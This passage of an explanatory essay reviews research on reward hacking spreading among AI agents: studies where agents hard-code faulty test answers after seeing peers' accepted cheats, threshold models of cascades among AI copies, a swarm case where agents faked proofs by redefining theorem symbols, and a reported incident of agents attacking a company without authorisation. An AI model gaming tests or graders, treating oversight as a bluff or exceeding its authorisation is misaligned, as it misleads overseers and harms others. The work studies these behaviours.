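Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

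Vaid then planted the same cheat in the record and varied what agents were told about it.

| What the record showed | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| The cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The cheat without a label, and a statement that passing code is accepted | 88% |
| The cheat, labelled accepted, and a line saying that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| The cheat with neither a label nor the statement | 64% |

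The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but on another, nobody copied the cheat.

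Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. When it could see one that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it understood the problem. Other models from the same developer may not all behave this way, since Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the system permits cheating, or they may just learn from the record a method that works, while every honest solution they could write would fail.

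The idea of permission explains why the label matters. The audit line reduced cheating from 96% to 68% without changing the method. Permission can also lead to cheating without an example. When single agents with an empty record read that passing code is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such statement. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), where they could still use the general trick but not the old code.

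But approval can't explain most of the increase. Seeing a teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement about acceptance, raised cheating from about 6% to 64%. Adding the label and the statement raised it by roughly another 32 percentage points.

Agents may have taken even the unlabelled cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed. An agent might reason that its teammate had the same instructions and would not have broken a rule that mattered. An experimenter could test this by showing agents the same code and saying that the teammate had never been told the rule. The code would be just as useful for cheating, but it would no longer suggest that breaking the rule was acceptable. Vaid's experiments didn't include this comparison.

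In one case, agents had no cheating to imitate. They saw the work of six honest teammates, all of whom had failed the faulty test, and 14% of these agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. They may have concluded from the failures that honest work could not pass.

Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. The readings were scaled so that an agent working alone scored 0 and an agent told that it could cheat scored 1. The score was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) when the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) when it showed the same cheat without labels. The model therefore seems to have treated the record partly as permission, but most of this effect was present without the label, and the two intervals overlap considerably.

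### When a peer admits to cheating

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents a similar choice but let them learn about a teammate's behaviour from a message instead of its code. They grouped the agents into 420 teams of three running the same model, and added a fourth member that they controlled to each team. This member was randomly assigned to say that it had cheated and that everyone did, to say that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or to stay silent.

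With a silent peer, 62.9% of agents cheated. The share rose to 66.2% with a peer who admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% with an honest one. Both effects were statistically significant. The models differed widely. Four of the seven cheated almost always or never, whatever the peer did, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent peer, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one.

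Timing explains some of these differences. The peer sent its message only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the faulty test's expected answer into their code, and none of them opened the message.

Some agents concluded more from the message than it could support. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had heard from a cheating peer described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent peer. Several called it the team's norm, although they had heard from only one teammate. The two Claude models never cheated, but they understood what the peer had done and mentioned its cheating in about 90% of their final reports.

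Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that cheating spread between the three agents they studied. This doesn't contradict Vaid's results, because the studies' designs differ in ways that affect what could spread.

| | Vaid | Ozer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What agents saw of a teammate's cheat | Working code for the same problem | A short message about a different problem |
| What the instructions forbade | Treating test inputs as special cases | Changing the test file |
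| Cheating without a cheating peer | 7% of agents working alone | 63% with a silent peer |
| How an agent's own cheat could reach others | The record showed it automatically | The agent had to post about it, against instructions |

Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything, so the others usually had nothing to learn from. Among DeepSeek agents whose teammates did post, 30 of the 46 who read a post cheated (65%), as did 15 of the 25 who read none (60%). These are too few cases to tell whether cheating would have spread if the agents had been able to see each other's work.

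## When does a whole population change its behaviour at once?

In the earlier sections, agents mostly watched each other to learn facts about the world, such as the colour of a box. Someone deciding whether to join a strike also needs to know what others are willing to do, because striking alone is much riskier than striking with everyone else. A small difference in how many others must be striking before each person will join can determine whether one person strikes or everyone does.

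### A crowd with one gap

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Earlier, for people gathering evidence, the word meant a level of confidence. At the threshold, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A person with a threshold of 0 is an instigator, who acts even if nobody else does. The model applies to riots, strikes, the adoption of new technologies and leaving a boring lecture.

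In Granovetter's main example, 100 people are standing in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the first event and one deranged troublemaker for the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

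The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round *t*, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

Chance can make similar crowds behave very differently. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 gather at random, Granovetter calculates that 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator. Another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot in large numbers.

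Whether someone joins a riot also depends on who their friends are. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and one woman, who will join once half the crowd seems to be rioting, gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 15 of her 20 friends are rioting, the share seems to her to be (48 + 15)/(100 + 20), or 52.5%, so she joins.

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them act somewhat at random. When a percentage *L* of the group is acting, someone with a threshold of *T*% acts in the next round with probability

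1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

where *m* measures how closely people follow their thresholds. People can also stop acting. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 12.2. Without randomness, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation, and the others stalled. With *m* at 0.2, which makes people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Random actions bridged the gaps between thresholds, so less predictable individuals made the group more predictable. In groups of ten, there were fewer such actions and the outcome remained uncertain.

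### When people hide what they want

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government tend to hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. A slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can persuade some of them to stop hiding their views. This makes the opposition look larger still, and support for the government may collapse.

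In Granovetter's second crowd, one more protester might be enough to change everyone's behaviour. Suppose the 100 people all want a new government, and one is protesting. If a stranger joins the protest, the two people with a threshold of 2 join as well. There are now four protesters, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and eventually everyone takes part, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

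An observer could not have predicted this from the quiet beforehand. Both contented people and discontented people who were waiting for others would have stayed at home, so the quiet was hardly evidence of support. People inside the crowd have the same problem because, like the confused students in the silent classroom, they may take others' behaviour at face value while knowing that their own is misleading. Kuran adds that the revolution will seem inevitable afterwards, because it brings so many hidden conflicts into the open.

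Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the whole group does. This applies even when everyone takes part. The last person to join the first crowd he describes did so only after 99 others had, and may have had little interest in rioting.

### What turnout can reveal

In her 1994 study of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued instead that the number of demonstrators informed people about the regime itself. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, notes that Kuran and Lohmann both emphasised how little information people have in an authoritarian state.

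Suppose a town has 1,000 ordinary residents and 30 committed opponents of the regime, who always march. A harsh regime would mistreat 400 of the ordinary residents, and a milder one would mistreat 200. One in ten mistreated residents will march. People therefore expect about 70 marchers if the regime is harsh and 50 if it is milder. When 70 people turn up, even a resident whom the regime has treated well has strong evidence that it is harsh.

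The 30 committed opponents convey no information because they would march under either regime. A turnout of 50 is evidence in the regime's favour, even though everyone who turned out is protesting against it.

In Granovetter's model, a large crowd can make joining safer for people who learn nothing from it about the regime, whereas in Lohmann's account it can change people's minds about the regime. Both effects may be at work at a real demonstration. A secret ballot would help to separate them, because safety in numbers hardly matters when nobody can see how anyone votes, while someone who has concluded that the regime is harsh may still vote against it.

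### Why copies may change all at once

Copies with the same policy and the same information have the same threshold for acting. If every copy needs 25 others to act first, none of them will start. But if 25 outsiders act where all the copies can see them, every copy acts in the next round.

Granovetter's formula shows how this differs from a population with varied thresholds. The table assumes 100 agents whose thresholds are normally distributed around 25, with any threshold below 0 counted as 0. Outsiders act first and keep acting. The second column gives the smallest number of outsiders that brings in everyone. The third shows how long the change takes with that many outsiders, from the first round in which at least 5% of the agents are acting to the first in which at least 95% are.

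| Standard deviation of thresholds | Outsiders needed | Rounds from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all identical) | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 14 |

It takes more to make similar agents start acting, because none is much readier to act than the rest. Similarity also removes the gradual rise in the number acting, so an observer who tracks that number gets no warning. With identical thresholds, it goes from zero to everyone in a single round.

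How long a round lasts depends on how quickly agents can see what others are doing. The nine rounds in the third row take nine hours if agents check once an hour, and nine minutes if they check once a minute. Seeing others' behaviour sooner speeds up the change, but varied agents still join one group after another.

When identical copies all change at once, nothing has spread between them. Each copy reacted to the same outsiders and would have done so without the others. A new instruction or a misleading file that all the copies read could have the same effect. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour that a shared environment triggers in many agents. An experimenter could tell the two apart by preventing some copies from seeing the others. If the isolated copies change at the same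 moment as the rest, the cause is probably something they all share.

Real copies are rarely this uniform, because language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. Suppose 100 copies all have a threshold of 15%, and *m* is again 0.2. Macy and Evtushenko's formula gives approximately 5 copies acting in the first round, then 11, 33, 97 and finally all 100. The randomness spreads the change over several rounds instead of one. If the threshold is 30%, one of the 100 copies acts by chance only about once every four rounds, and it usually stops again before others follow. About 25 copies would have to act at the same time to start a cascade.

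Copies may also be able to start a change in behaviour without outsiders or chance. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would join if one other person acted, but nobody wants to be first. People may not know that the others are equally willing. A copy that knows the others share its policy and situation can work out their thresholds from its own. Like the copies in the prisoner's dilemma, it may then act because it expects the others to act too.

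This inference fails if the copies' contexts differ in ways that affect their behaviour. A copy that has spent hours on an impossible task may be more willing to break a rule than one that has just started. The two copies then have different thresholds despite having identical weights, and neither can be sure of the other's.

All these calculations assume that agents have thresholds. Kuran's explanation would apply to AI agents only if they had lasting wishes, hid them under pressure, and became more willing to reveal them as more of their peers did so. The calculations show what would follow if agents behaved this way, but they are not evidence that any AI agents do. Agents that copy a teammate's cheat, as in the controlled experiments described earlier, may just have learned a method that works.

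### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a sudden change in behaviour among nearly identical agents. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems of widely varying difficulty, including some that nobody had solved. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, a technology site, they also had the same core instructions, but each had a randomly assigned mathematical persona.

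The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The instructions said that the grader would detect any attempt to get round its checks and give the submission no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true, and the grader accepted the result. Other agents worked out the method from the fake proofs in the library, and some later learned of it through messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had faked proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

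Clark reports that the researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, so the whole population did not change its behaviour at once, but together those 14 finished every remaining problem. Someone who looked only at the number of solved problems would greatly overestimate how far the cheating had spread. Of the 38 agents who noticed the cheating, 24 objected. The other 62 never saw it, so their behaviour is not evidence of how many peers would have had to cheat before they did too.

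Some of the agents that cheated had drawn an inference from what they saw. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one that saw its peers' fake proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Suppose an agent thought it 90% likely that the grader caught 95% of cheats, and 10% likely that it caught none. After seeing one cheat accepted, the agent should lower the first probability from 90% to 0.9 × 0.05/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1), or about 31%. Seeing more fake proofs of the same kind accepted would add little evidence, because a grader that missed the trick once would probably miss it again.

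The agents had good evidence that the grader could not detect the trick. They had much weaker evidence that they would never be penalized, because the researchers might still review the proofs later. The accepted proofs also didn't show that cheating was permitted.

Competition gave agents another reason to cheat. The first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed that problem permanently, so each accepted fake proof left honest agents with fewer problems to work on. One agent tried to compete honestly but started cheating after cheaters had repeatedly finished first. Its decision may have depended less on how many others were cheating than on how many problems were left.

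The whistleblowers had seen the same flaw but reported it instead of exploiting it. One checked the library and warned three peers that the proofs were fake. Another confirmed that the trick worked, refused to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several suggested ways to repair the grader. So the belief that fake proofs would pass spread to more agents than the cheating did. The whistleblowers couldn't remove the fake proofs, and nobody was reading the feedback channel where they complained.

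Nearly identical agents ended up in different groups, perhaps because of their personas, what each had seen, or chance. The Next Web and tbreak report that the split appeared again in independent runs, so the group may be more predictable than any one agent in it.

A much larger share of agents joined in during an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested attacked another company without authorisation. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that over about ten hours, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents that had been present for at least four hours beforehand, although some took part only briefly. Anderson describes one agent that justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing the same. He cautions that the agents may have been inclined to misbehave before they encountered each other. The agents also exchanged messages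 throughout, so the incident cannot show how much they inferred from each other's behaviour alone.
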